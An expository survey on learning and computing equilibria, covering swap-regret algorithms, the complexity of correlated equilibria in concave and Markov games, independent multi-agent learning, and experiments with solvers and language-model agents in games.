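Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2007 how to turn a rule with low regret into one with low swap regret. The player runs a separate copy of the rule, such as multiplicative weights, for each of its N actions. The copy for action a suggests a mixed strategy to use in place of a. The player then chooses probabilities that stay the same when it replaces every action with its copy's suggestion, as in the driver's balanced flows. Each copy's low regret ensures that no single replacement for its action would have gained much.

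The cost of running N copies is that learning takes about N times as many rounds. With 100 actions, reducing swap regret to 0.01 takes about 2.3 million rounds instead of 23,000. Blum and Mansour asked whether a faster method exists. Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, and Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023), in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, independently found one that is exponentially faster in N for any fixed ε:

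| Guarantee | Rounds needed, up to constant factors |
|---|---|
| **Regret ε, multiplicative weights** | log N/ε² |
| **Swap regret ε, Blum and Mansour** | N log N/ε² |
| **Swap regret ε, the 2023 method** | (log N/ε²)^(O(1/ε)) |
| **Swap regret ε, lower limit for any method** | the smaller of N^(1−o(1))/ε² and 2^(Ω(1/ε)) |

The method runs ordinary low-regret learners at d different speeds and plays an equal mixture of their strategies. The fastest updates every round, the next every M rounds, the next every M² rounds, and so on, where M is the number of updates a learner needs to reach regret ε. Each learner restarts after M updates.

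A slow learner keeps the same strategy throughout a block of rounds, so replacing its actions can earn at most as much as the best fixed action in each block. The next faster learner restarts in each block and has low regret, so it earns nearly that much. When we add up the possible gains at all d speeds, most of the terms cancel, so the swap regret is at most ε + 1/d after M^d rounds.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the accuracy required. For a billion actions and a swap regret of 0.5, three speeds are enough, and the formula gives about 52 million rounds, compared with 41 billion for Blum and Mansour's method. For a swap regret of 0.1, the new method needs fewer rounds only with more than about 10⁶¹ actions. A game with 203 yes-or-no decisions has that many strategies, so the method is still useful for games like poker. Dagan and colleagues show that, for any constant ε, the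 method finds an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium of such a game in time polynomial in the size of the game tree.

The faster rate also requires the learner's payoff each round to be the average over its mixed strategy. If the learner must play a single action each round, Blum and Mansour's dependence on N is essentially the best possible.

The new method also lets two players with N actions each find an approximate correlated equilibrium with constant error by exchanging a number of bits polynomial in log N. For approximate Nash equilibria, Göös and Rubinstein's lower bound is nearly N² bits. Peng and Rubinstein also show that N payoff queries are enough, up to logarithmic factors, which was the first proof that approximate correlated equilibria take fewer queries than approximate Nash equilibria.

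### Concave games and wider families of deviations

In a concave game, each player chooses a point in a convex region, such as a way of dividing a budget among fifty projects, and its payoff is a concave function of its own choice. The player has infinitely many options, so it is impossible to list every possible replacement for a choice. One response is to consider only deviations in a chosen family Φ. A distribution over joint choices is a Φ-equilibrium if no player can gain by applying a function in Φ to its recommended choice. By the same argument as for regret and swap regret, players with low regret relative to Φ reach an approximate Φ-equilibrium.

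Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, map out how the difficulty grows with the family, for a fixed number of players:

| Deviations in Φ | Finding a Φ-equilibrium of a concave game |
|---|---|
| **Constant functions (coarse correlated equilibrium)** | ordinary low-regret learning works |
| **Linear functions** | polynomial time |
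| **Functions with polynomially many parameters** | polynomial time in 1/ε; polynomial in log(1/ε) if payoffs are quadratic |
| **All functions (correlated equilibrium)** | PPAD-hard at inverse-polynomial ε, even if payoffs are quadratic |

For families with polynomially many parameters and general concave payoffs, finding an equilibrium to within an exponentially small error is at least as hard as finding the fixed point of a contraction, a map that brings all points closer together. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding such fixed points in general. The hardness holds even when each player has only one permitted deviation.

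The PPAD-hardness result is surprising because the set of correlated equilibria is convex, and earlier PPAD-hardness proofs didn't work for convex sets of solutions. The proof uses a game in which one player chooses x to be close to y, and the other chooses y to be close to f(x). In a Nash equilibrium, x is a fixed point of f. In a correlated equilibrium, each recommended x must equal the average of the y values recommended with it, and each recommended y must equal the average of f(x) over the x values recommended with it. Every recommended x is therefore an average of values of f at recommended points. Anagnostides and colleagues call a finite set of points with this property a fixed set.

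A fixed set can be far from any fixed point. For example, f(x) = 1 − x swaps 0 and 1, so {0, 1} is a fixed set, but the only fixed point is 1/2. The proof therefore replaces f with a slower map that moves each point x only a small fraction α of the way to f(x). If the slower map cycles through k points, they must all be close together, so f moves them all by nearly the same amount in nearly the same direction. Since the movements around the cycle add up to zero, each one must be tiny, and every point in the cycle is an approximate fixed point of f.

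In a general fixed set, each point may be an average of several images, so a single value of α isn't enough. The proof runs copies of f at many speeds at once, with the same averaging pattern for each, and shows that at least one copy contains an approximate fixed point. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supplied this part of the argument.

The result applies to algorithms that output a correlated equilibrium with at most a given polynomial number of combinations, and the required accuracy depends on that number. With a larger error, fixed sets are easy to find. If we start anywhere and apply f repeatedly, the first 1/ε points form an ε-approximate fixed set.

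The hardness extends to games with a constant number of players in which linear inequalities define each player's options and payoffs are linear in each player's own choice. For inverse-polynomial errors, the proof of this extension assumes the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. How hard it is to compute a correlated equilibrium in poker-like games at such errors remains open. But Anagnostides and colleagues prove unconditionally that any learner needs exponentially many rounds to guarantee inverse-polynomial swap regret in these games. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* shows that even coarse correlated equilibria can be hard to find in games with changing states.

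### Weaknesses of coarse correlated equilibria

Ordinary low regret is easy to achieve, but it guarantees little about how players behave. In the skidding example, drivers skid half the time although stopping normally always earns 0.5 more. If revving the engine were a version of going that earned 0.3 less, the drivers could alternate between skidding and revving and still earn 2.6 on average, more than the 2.5 from any fixed action. Every action they took would then be strictly dominated, meaning that another action always earns more, and a correlated equilibrium never includes such actions.

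Some learning rules may do better than the guarantee. After 1,000 rounds with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1 and a learning rate of η = 0.04, a driver using multiplicative weights is less than 2% as likely to skid as to stop, whatever the other driver does.

Peng and Rubinstein report that an opponent who knows how a learner works can exploit some common low-regret rules. But if the learner has low swap regret, they report, the opponent can earn no more in the long run than it could by publicly committing to a strategy in advance. Anagnostides and colleagues note that pricing algorithms with low regret may still collude, and that low swap regret can help to prevent this.

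Correlated equilibria of both kinds are also much less specific predictions than Nash equilibria. Chicken has three Nash equilibria but infinitely many correlated ones, including every mixture of the three. The average payoff per driver ranges from 2 to 3.33 even among the correlated equilibria that treat the drivers alike.

Finding a good equilibrium can be much harder than finding any equilibrium at all. In the max-cut game, the players' total payoff is twice the weight of the edges between the two sides, and the largest cut is a pure equilibrium. The best correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium therefore puts all its probability on largest cuts, so finding it and sampling from it would solve an NP-hard problem. Siddharth Barman and Katrina Ligett proved in 2015 that, in compactly described games with many players, it is NP-hard even to find a coarse correlated equilibrium with a higher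 total payoff than the worst one.

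## Games with changing states and reinforcement learning agents

The games so far have the same payoffs in every round, but reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards by trial and error, usually act in environments that their own actions change. The standard model of such situations is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In these games even a coarse correlated equilibrium can be PPAD-hard to find, depending on how much information the players' strategies can use.

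### A game with two states

A Markov game has a finite set of states. In each round, the current state and the players' actions determine everyone's payoffs and the probability of each possible next state. Payoffs t rounds in the future usually count γᵗ times as much as immediate ones, where the discount factor γ is less than 1. A player's value at a state is the expected discounted sum of the player's payoffs from that state on.

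Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, give an example with γ = 3/4 in which only one player acts in each state:

| State | Who acts | Action | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | player 1 | keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **1** | player 1 | send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| **2** | player 2 | keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **2** | player 2 | send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

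A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. A Markov policy may also depend on the round number, and a history-dependent policy may depend on everything the player has seen.

This game has exactly one stationary equilibrium, and both players randomise in it. Player 1 can get a value of 4 in state 1 by always keeping. To be willing to send, it must also get 4 from sending, so its value in state 2 must be 4 ÷ 3/4 = 16/3. If player 2 sends with probability q, that value is

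(1 − q)(3 + ¾ × 16/3) + q(¾ × 4) = 7 − 4q,

which gives q = 5/12. A similar calculation shows that player 1 sends with probability 2/3.

If policies may depend on the round number, nobody needs to randomise. The players are also at an equilibrium if they repeat this five-round pattern forever:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1, in state 1** | keep | keep | keep | send | send |
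| **Player 2, in state 2** | keep | keep | send | send | keep |

Value iteration, which starts from a final round and works backwards, can find the repeating pattern. Zinkevich and colleagues tested several versions of this method on random games with ten states and three actions per player. In 26% of the games, no version reached a stationary equilibrium, but one version reached a repeating pattern in about 99% of all the games.

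### Stationary equilibria are in PPAD

Every discounted Markov game has a stationary Nash equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Deng, Mguni and colleagues, 2021) proves that finding an approximate one is PPAD-complete, even when the error is exponentially small. The problem is PPAD-hard because a Markov game with one state and γ = 0 is an ordinary one-shot game, for which finding an approximate equilibrium is already PPAD-hard.

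The proof that the problem is in PPAD applies Nash's map separately at each state, with the player's value in place of its payoff. The fixed points are again the equilibria, because a player who can gain by changing its policy can also gain by changing it at just one state. The harder step is to show that a small change in the policies can't move the map's output too far. In the two-state game, the output moves at most about 14,000 times as far as the policies do. This bound grows only polynomially with the size of the game and 1/(1 − γ), so the earlier grid argument works.

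### Hardness when players take turns

*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that finding a stationary Nash equilibrium to within a small constant error is PPAD-hard, even in turn-taking games with two players and a discount factor of γ = 1/2. Each state in such a game presents one player with a simple choice, so the difficulty can't come from a hard payoff table.

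The two-state game shows how states can act as gates. Player 1 does best to send if player 2 sends with probability below 5/12 and to keep if the probability is above 5/12, so player 1 acts as a NOT gate. Player 2 does best to send only if player 1 sends with probability above 2/3, so player 2 acts as a copying gate. No assignment of 0 and 1 satisfies this loop, so both players must randomise. Daskalakis and colleagues build circuits from such states.

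When only one player acts in each state, a shared signal can't help players coordinate their actions within a state. Every stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is therefore equivalent to a stationary Nash equilibrium and just as hard to find.

This result requires the players to be near equilibrium from every starting state. If they only need to be near equilibrium on average over a random starting state, they can play badly in a few of the S states without adding much to the average error. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that this version is hard when the error is a small constant divided by S. They also prove it for a constant error by assuming the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which OpenAI has since proved.

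Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, found a simpler proof based on PureCircuit. It shows that finding an approximate equilibrium is hard for any error below about 0.0006 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. They also showed that finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player turn-taking game is in PPAD. With three players, the exact probabilities may be irrational.

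### Why averaging no longer works

In an ordinary game, a player who uses one strategy in half the rounds and another in the rest earns the same on average as a player who mixes the two equally, if the others' strategies stay fixed. Values in Markov games don't average in this way. Suppose player 2 always keeps and play starts in state 1. Player 1's value is 4 if it always keeps and 9 if it always sends, so choosing one of these policies by a coin toss at the start gives 6.5 on average. A stationary policy that sends with probability 1/2 gives 8, because a player who keeps in one round gets another chance to send in the next. If it sends with probability p, the value is

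4(1 + 8p)/(1 + 3p),

which isn't linear in p.

With several states, a joint policy π gives player i the values

(I − γP^π)⁻¹ r^π,

where r^π lists the player's expected payoffs in each state and P^π contains the probabilities of moving between states. Changing π changes both, so the conditions for a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium aren't linear inequalities in π, and linear programming doesn't solve them directly.

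The problem is also hard when players don't take turns. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* shows that finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete even when both players affect the payoffs but only one controls the state. This holds although the players' actions can be correlated in these games and a coarse correlated equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium. Low-regret learning is still efficient here. It produces a list of stationary policies, and the players use one shared random draw at the start to choose which one to follow throughout. The problem is hard only if their actions aren't allowed to depend on that draw.

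### Learning time-dependent equilibria

Coarse correlated equilibria are easy to compute if policies may depend on the round number. Because of discounting, we can ignore all but about the first ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ) rounds, which is 19 for γ = 3/4 and ε = 0.01. In the last of these rounds, each state is an ordinary game, and linear programming finds a coarse correlated equilibrium. We add its discounted payoffs to the payoff tables for the previous round, solve those games, and continue backwards. With 100 states, this takes 1,900 linear programs.

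Agents that don't know the game must also explore it. Daskalakis and colleagues designed an algorithm for this called SPoCMAR. The agents learn over many episodes, playing the game from the start in each one. SPoCMAR again works backwards, but each player runs a low-regret algorithm in every state instead of solving a linear program. It assigns the highest possible payoff to states the players have rarely visited, which encourages them to go there. It also saves policies that reach each newly explored state, so that the players can return to it, and stops when it finds no new states they can reach often enough.

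For H rounds, S states and at most A actions per player, SPoCMAR needs at most about

H¹⁰S³A/ε³

episodes, up to constants and logarithms. For H = 10, S = 10, A = 5 and ε = 0.1, this is 5 × 10¹⁶, so the guarantee is polynomial but far from practical. The formula does avoid the number of joint actions, which is nearly 10 million for ten players with five actions each. V-learning, an earlier algorithm, also avoids it, but *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that the policies it produces depend on history.

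### Independent learners

SPoCMAR requires its players to share a source of random numbers. In *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) asked whether agents can do without this shared source if each tries to keep its regret low. A player's regret here is how much more it would have earned per episode by using the best single policy, which may depend on history, against the policies the others used.

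Memory can help even in a game with one state and two rounds. Suppose player 2 chooses 1 or 2 at random in the first round and repeats that choice in the second. Player 1 earns 1/2 in the first round if player 2 chooses 1, and 1/2 in the second round if it matches player 2's choice. Every Markov policy for player 1 earns 1/2 on average. If player 1 remembers its first payoff, it can infer player 2's choice and earn 3/4 on average.

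Foster and colleagues prove three limits on finding a sequence of independently chosen policies that gives every player low regret:

| Players | Policies the agents may use | What the limit says |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | Markov | no polynomial-time algorithm, unless PPAD = P |
| **3** | any that a small circuit can compute | no polynomial-time algorithm, unless randomised algorithms can solve PPAD in polynomial time |
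| **m, in an unknown game** | any | about 2^(Ω(m)) queries or exponentially many episodes, with no unproved assumption |

The computational limits apply even if a single program knows the game and chooses every player's policies. They concern inverse-polynomial regret, but for two players using Markov policies, the limit also holds for some constant level of regret if the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD is true.

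For two players, the proof starts from an ordinary game with n actions per player and has them repeat it n times per episode. Suppose they have low regret over T episodes, and one player then deviates in a replay of a randomly chosen episode. This player doesn't know which episode it is in, but it can learn to predict its opponent's strategy from the opponent's actions. A method similar to multiplicative weights does this with a total excess error of at most ln T, which is about 14 for a million episodes. If n is much larger than ln T, the predictions are accurate in most rounds, and the player can best respond to them. Low regret means that this deviation gains little for either player, so the players must have used an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game in some round of some episode. A computer can find it by checking every round, state and episode.

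This argument fails if the other player's policy can depend on history, because that player could detect the deviation and punish it. Foster and colleagues therefore add a third player, the kibitzer, who names one of the other players and an action for it. The kibitzer earns whatever that player would gain by switching to that action, and the named player loses the same amount. Punishment doesn't work against the kibitzer, because some choice always earns it at least 0. Foster and colleagues left open whether the problem is hard for two players with history-dependent policies.

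Shared random numbers remove the difficulty. Agents could run V-learning for the first 10,000 of a million episodes and then use a common random seed to follow the equilibrium that V-learning found. AI agents that can agree on a seed in advance could do this easily.

Slower independent learning is also possible. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, give a method whose error after T episodes of H rounds shrinks like

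T^(−3/(3H + 1)).

With ten rounds, reducing the error to one tenth takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ times as many episodes. In discounted games, only a logarithmic number of rounds matter, so the method takes quasi-polynomial time. Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove that, under the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, no polynomial-time method whose output must be a mixture of polynomially many independent policies can find such equilibria at every inverse-polynomial accuracy.

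All these results assume that every player follows the algorithm. Against an arbitrary opponent whose actions the learner can't see, keeping regret low can take a number of episodes exponential in H. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a weaker benchmark, based on the value of a Nash equilibrium. Its algorithm's total shortfall from this benchmark over K episodes is at most about H^(3/2)S√(AK), so the bound on the average shortfall per episode falls to a tenth when K is 100 times larger.

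### Games with better guarantees

Independent learners can reach a Nash equilibrium in Markov potential games, where a potential tracks the players' values as their policies change. Each agent can simply adjust its own policy in the direction that raises its value fastest. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) collects the known rates:

| Game and method | Steps to a Nash equilibrium with error ε |
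|---|---|
| **Two-player zero-sum, known game, Shapley's method** | about log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) |
| **Markov potential game, exact gradients** | about 1/ε² |
| **Markov potential game, gradients estimated from play** | about 1/ε^4.5 |

For ε = 0.01, the last two rates give 10,000 and a billion steps, ignoring factors that depend on the game. According to *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026), the number of steps needed with exact gradients depends on the sum of the players' numbers of actions, not on their product. Reaching an exponentially small error is still CLS-hard, since ordinary potential games are a special case.

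For two-player zero-sum games, Shapley's method works backwards as above, solving a zero-sum game in every state at each step. Each step multiplies the error in the values by γ, so when γ = 3/4, 17 steps reduce the error to less than a hundredth of its original size. The method becomes slow as γ approaches 1. Hansen and Nie report that approximating the values is in UEOPL, a class inside CLS, but that the exact complexity of finding optimal strategies was still open in 2025.

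Learning is slower for players who see only their own actions and payoffs. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) cites a lower bound showing that, even in games with one state, the distance between these players' latest strategies and equilibrium can shrink no faster than t^(−1/4), where t is the number of rounds. At that rate, getting ten times closer takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

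### Copying experts who play an equilibrium

Agents might avoid the PPAD-hard search for an equilibrium by imitating experts who already play one. However, *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that even when the experts' recorded play is imitated perfectly, a player can still gain an amount proportional to 1/(1 − γ) by deviating, which is as bad as possible up to a constant factor.

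The problem lies in states that the experts never visit. Suppose each expert avoids a certain state because the other's response there would leave it worse off. The recordings don't show this response, so the imitators may respond differently, and an agent may then gain by entering the state.

Recording how often the experts visit each state isn't enough either. In one of Bergerault and colleagues' games, the imitators visit every state exactly as often as the experts, but each earns −1 per round while the experts average 2/3.

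Imitation is safer if each expert's policy is best whatever the others do. With n players and an average copying error of δ, no player can then gain more than about nδ/(1 − γ)² by changing policy. But for two players, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is about 200, which is roughly the largest gain possible, because a player's total payoff ranges from −100 to 100.

Agents can do much better if they can ask the experts what they would do in unfamiliar states. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that needs about 1/ε⁸ queries to learn an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, or 1/ε⁴ if it can also use a procedure that computes best responses. A later algorithm, MAIL-WARM, explores the game before querying the experts and needs only about 1/ε² queries (*Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, 2026). For ε = 0.1, these rates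 give 100 million, 10,000 and 100 queries, ignoring other factors. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) proves that no method can improve on the 1/ε² rate in general, because two games whose equilibrium values differ by only ε can produce almost identical expert play.

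## Whether the hardness appears in practice

The hardness results describe the worst case, and their proofs use games built out of circuits, which don't resemble trading or poker. In tests on more ordinary games, solvers quickly find equilibria of most benchmark games but fail on a few types. Simple learning rules often fail to converge, even in games that a computer could solve.

### Solvers on benchmark games

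Porter, Nudelman and Shoham compared the Lemke–Howson algorithm with an improved form of support enumeration in *Simple Search Methods For Finding A Nash Equilibrium* (2005). Their method first tries small sets of actions of equal size, one for each player, and skips any set that includes an action the player could always improve on, given what the opponent might still play. With 300 actions per player, there are 90,000 pairs of single actions and about 2 billion pairs of two-action sets, but more than 10¹⁸⁰ pairs of sets in total.

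The test games came from GAMUT, a program that generates games of many types from the research literature, including price competition, polymatrix games and location games. Porter and colleagues drew 100 two-player games from each of 24 types and gave each method 30 minutes per game. They also varied the number of actions and the correlation between the players' payoffs:

| Two-player games | Support search | Lemke–Howson |
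|---|---|---|
| **24 types, 300 actions** | lower median time on every type | solved more games on only one type |
| **Independent random payoffs, 100 to 1,000 actions** | solved every game | solved none with more than 600 actions |
| **Payoff correlation of −0.9, 300 actions** | solved none | solved none |

Much of this success comes from the games tested, which often have pure equilibria. When all payoffs are independent random numbers, a large two-player game has a pure equilibrium with probability about 1 − 1/e, or 63%, and the search finds it almost at once. Porter and colleagues found that games from GAMUT's more structured types were also likely to have one.

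Both methods slow down abruptly as the players' interests become more opposed. For support search, the slowdown occurs at correlations between 0 and −0.3, where pure equilibria become rare and the remaining equilibria tend to use about half of each player's actions. With 300 actions per player, there are about 10¹⁷⁸ pairs of sets of that size. At a correlation of exactly −1 the game is zero-sum and linear programming solves it, so the difficult games are those that are nearly, but not exactly, zero-sum. In 2012 Gatti, Patrini and colleagues tested newer algorithms and reported much the same pattern. They could easily solve or approximate almost all known benchmark types, except for a GAMUT class of games with randomly correlated payoffs.

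A version of support search for more players also did well. It found an equilibrium in most random games with six players and up to eight actions each, while two older solvers found none when players had seven or eight actions.

### Adding noise to the worst case

Benchmarks can't show whether hard games are rare, because people choose which games to include. Smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng developed, is a more general test. An adversary chooses the worst input, and random noise then changes every number in it slightly. If an algorithm is usually fast after the noise, its bad inputs are isolated and would probably not appear in real data. Spielman and Teng proved in 2004 that this is true of the simplex algorithm for linear programming, which is exponentially slow on some inputs but fast in practice.

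Lemke–Howson resembles the simplex algorithm, and it too has exponentially long paths on some games. According to *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, the most common question at talks on smoothed analysis was whether the simplex result extended to Lemke–Howson. It probably does not. If noise changes each payoff by at most σ, the gain from any switch of strategy changes by at most 2σ, so an exact equilibrium of the noisy game is a 2σ-approximate equilibrium of the original. If noisy games were easy, we could therefore approximate an equilibrium of any game by adding noise, but finding such an approximation is PPAD-hard when σ is inverse-polynomial. *Computing Nash Equilibria* concludes that no method, including Lemke–Howson, is fast on these noisy games unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time.

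This argument doesn't cover constant noise, such as 0.01, because constant errors are much easier to achieve. Chen, Deng and Teng conjectured that a polynomial-time algorithm exists in that case. *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria* (Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues, 2020) proved that the problem is still PPAD-hard under randomised reductions for some constant amount of noise.

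The proof by Boodaghians and colleagues makes many copies of each action in a hard game. If a player spreads its probability evenly over 10,000 copies, random noise of up to 0.1 in either direction averages out to about 0.0006, which leaves the original payoffs almost unchanged. But the players might concentrate on a few copies where the noise raises both their payoffs. To prevent this, the proof adds a large random zero-sum game. Any cell that is unusually good for one player is then unusually bad for the other, so every equilibrium is spread over many actions.

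The proof needs a huge number of copies. It turns a hard game with b actions into one with b¹⁰⁰, so ten actions become 10¹⁰⁰. The result rules out a general guarantee for noisy games, but gives little indication of how difficult a noisy game with 300 actions is likely to be.

### Why noise helps with local max-cut

Noise has a different effect on local max-cut, the PLS-complete game in which players try to be on the opposite side from their neighbours. Michael Etscheid and Heiko Röglin proved in 2014 that, with noisy weights, better-response play is likely to finish in quasi-polynomially many moves. In 2017 Omer Angel and colleagues proved a polynomial bound for games in which every pair of players interacts.

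The reason is easiest to see when each player has few neighbours. Suppose 1,000 players have five edges each, and each weight includes independent noise spread evenly over a range of 0.1. A player's gain from switching depends only on which of its neighbours are on its side, so there are at most 32 possible gains per player and 32,000 in total. The chance that a particular one lies between 0 and δ is at most 10δ. With δ = 3 × 10⁻⁸, the chance that any of them does is about 1%. Otherwise every improving move adds at least δ to the cut. If weights are at most 1, the cut can't exceed 2,500, so play ends within about 80 billion moves. That is still a lot, but nowhere near 2¹⁰⁰⁰. (When players have many neighbours, there are too many possible gains for this argument, and the proofs consider sequences of moves instead.)

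In local max-cut, play can last very long only through a long series of tiny gains, which noise makes unlikely. Paths in End-of-Line have no score that must rise by a minimum amount at each step, so noise can't shorten them in the same way. Players in a general two-player game can also average the noise away by mixing over many actions. The worst case is therefore a better guide to finding mixed equilibria of general games than to better-response play in max-cut games, although the max-cut results don't automatically extend to every PLS problem.

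### Learning in random games

Even an easy game may be difficult for players who follow a simple rule. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players with 50 actions each in games with random payoffs. They used a form of experience-weighted attraction, a rule that economists have fitted to human play. Each player keeps a score Q(a) for each action a, and updates it to

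(1 − α)Q(a) + u(a),

where u(a) is what the action would earn against the opponent's current strategy. The player then chooses a with probability proportional to e^(βQ(a)). A large α means that players forget quickly, and a large β means that they respond strongly to differences in the scores. With α = 0, the rule is multiplicative weights.

Strategies settled down when players forgot quickly and the game was close to zero-sum. When players had long memories and their payoffs were uncorrelated, the strategies usually kept changing, either in a repeating cycle or chaotically. In the most chaotic example, the probability of playing an action fell as low as 10⁻⁷² between periods when it was played often.

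Adding players makes this worse. For uncorrelated payoffs and a large number of actions, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, calculated that p players settle on a unique fixed point only if

α/β > √(e(p − 1)).

The threshold is about 1.6 for two players and 4.9 for ten, so ten players must forget three times as fast as two for the same β. Simulations with two to five players roughly agreed, although five players could have only four actions each because the payoff tables grow so quickly. Outside the stable region, players with opposed interests usually behaved chaotically, while those with similar interests settled at one of several fixed points.

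Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, tested six rules, including fictitious play and the replicator dynamic, on 1,000 random two-player games with 20 actions each. They ran each rule from 100 starting points per game. Failures to converge were more common in games with large best-reply cycles, in which players who take turns choosing their best responses go round in a loop. Such cycles are normal in large games:

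| Random two-player games | Share of games |
|---|---|
| **30 actions, uncorrelated payoffs: at least one cycle** | 84% |
| **30 actions, uncorrelated payoffs: no pure equilibrium** | 36% |
| **10 actions, correlation of −0.7: no cycles** | 2.7% |

Competition made convergence less likely here, but Galla and Farmer found that nearly zero-sum games were the most stable. Their players adjusted in much smaller steps, which may explain the difference.

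Sometimes a small change to the learning rule is enough to make play converge. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) studies players who take turns best responding. In large games with more than two players, a fixed order of turns almost never leads to a pure equilibrium, while a random order almost always does if one exists. But reaching it may take a very long time. With 50 players and two actions each, a given combination of actions in a random game is an equilibrium with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so play would typically need roughly 10¹⁵ moves to find one.

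In these simulations, ordinary learning rules often fail in ordinary games, but this doesn't show that the games are hard to solve. Support search would quickly solve many of the two-player games in which the rules cycled.

### Settled play and exploitability

To find out whether players are near an equilibrium, we can measure how much they could gain by deviating. NashConv adds up these gains:

NashConv(x) = Σᵢ [max_a uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x)].

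NashConv is zero exactly when x is a Nash equilibrium. In the game of chicken, two drivers who each stop with probability 0.6 could gain 0.12 each by always going, so NashConv is 0.24. In two-player zero-sum games, researchers also call NashConv exploitability, and some papers, including *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026), divide it by two to get the average gain per player.

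Players can settle on strategies that aren't near an equilibrium. Under Galla and Farmer's rule, a player's scores stop changing when Q(a) = u(a)/α, and the player then chooses each action with probability proportional to e^((β/α)u(a)). With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, a player with two actions, one of which always earns 1 more than the other, settles on choosing the better one only 62% of the time and could earn 0.38 more per round by always choosing it. The high values of α/β that make play settle also make players insensitive to their payoffs, so convergence in these simulations doesn't imply convergence to a Nash equilibrium.

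*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in simulated markets where the seller with the lower price gets all the customers. The only equilibrium prices in a single round are close to cost. When both sellers used UCB, a rule that favours options it has tried less often, prices stayed 93% of the way from cost to the maximum allowed. This market had the highest NashConv of the 28 tested, because either seller could have gained a lot by undercutting the other.

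Average behaviour can be misleading too. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that players may choose actions at equilibrium frequencies and still be exploitable from round to round. Someone who plays rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation uses each a third of the time, but an opponent who notices the pattern can win every round.

Exploitability is often hard to measure in large games because it requires computing a best response to the other players' strategies. Researchers can train an opponent to look for weaknesses, but this gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

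### Poker and Diplomacy

The best-known successes in many-player games were judged by results against human players, not by closeness to equilibrium. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus (2019) learned six-player no-limit Texas hold'em mostly by playing against copies of itself. Over 10,000 hands at tables with five elite professionals, it won an average of 4.8 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. Meta's Cicero (2022) combined a language model with planning to play Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation and conquest. In 40 anonymous online games, its average score was more than double that of the human players.

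Both results show that a program can beat strong human players without a guarantee of reaching equilibrium. They don't measure how much an opponent could gain by training against the program, or how far the players' strategies were from a Nash equilibrium. Even a program that plays its part of an equilibrium may do badly in such games if the other players follow a different one. In chicken, for example, two drivers will crash if each plays the equilibrium in which the other swerves.

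### Language-model agents

Most experiments with language models use small games where the equilibrium is easy to calculate. Comparisons with Nash usually use the single-round equilibrium. In a repeated market, high prices may also be an equilibrium if each seller expects a price cut to provoke retaliation.

Some language models fail to calculate equilibria. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, for equilibrium strategies in unfamiliar zero-sum games. With four attempts per game, it got reasonably close in 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. After training on solved games with two or three actions, it got that close in 61% of games with five. Linear programming solves all of these games efficiently, so PPAD-hardness does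 not explain the failures.

In other experiments, the agents' instructions affected whether they reached equilibrium more than the difficulty of calculating it did. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had Gemini Pro agents bid for shares of a resource. Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round converged to the Nash equilibrium, where two agents each bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. When the prompt described a longer game and suggested low bids as a signal of cooperation, the agents learned to bid much less. If both bid 0.1, each earns 0.9, but either could earn about 1.21 in a single round by raising its bid to 0.35.

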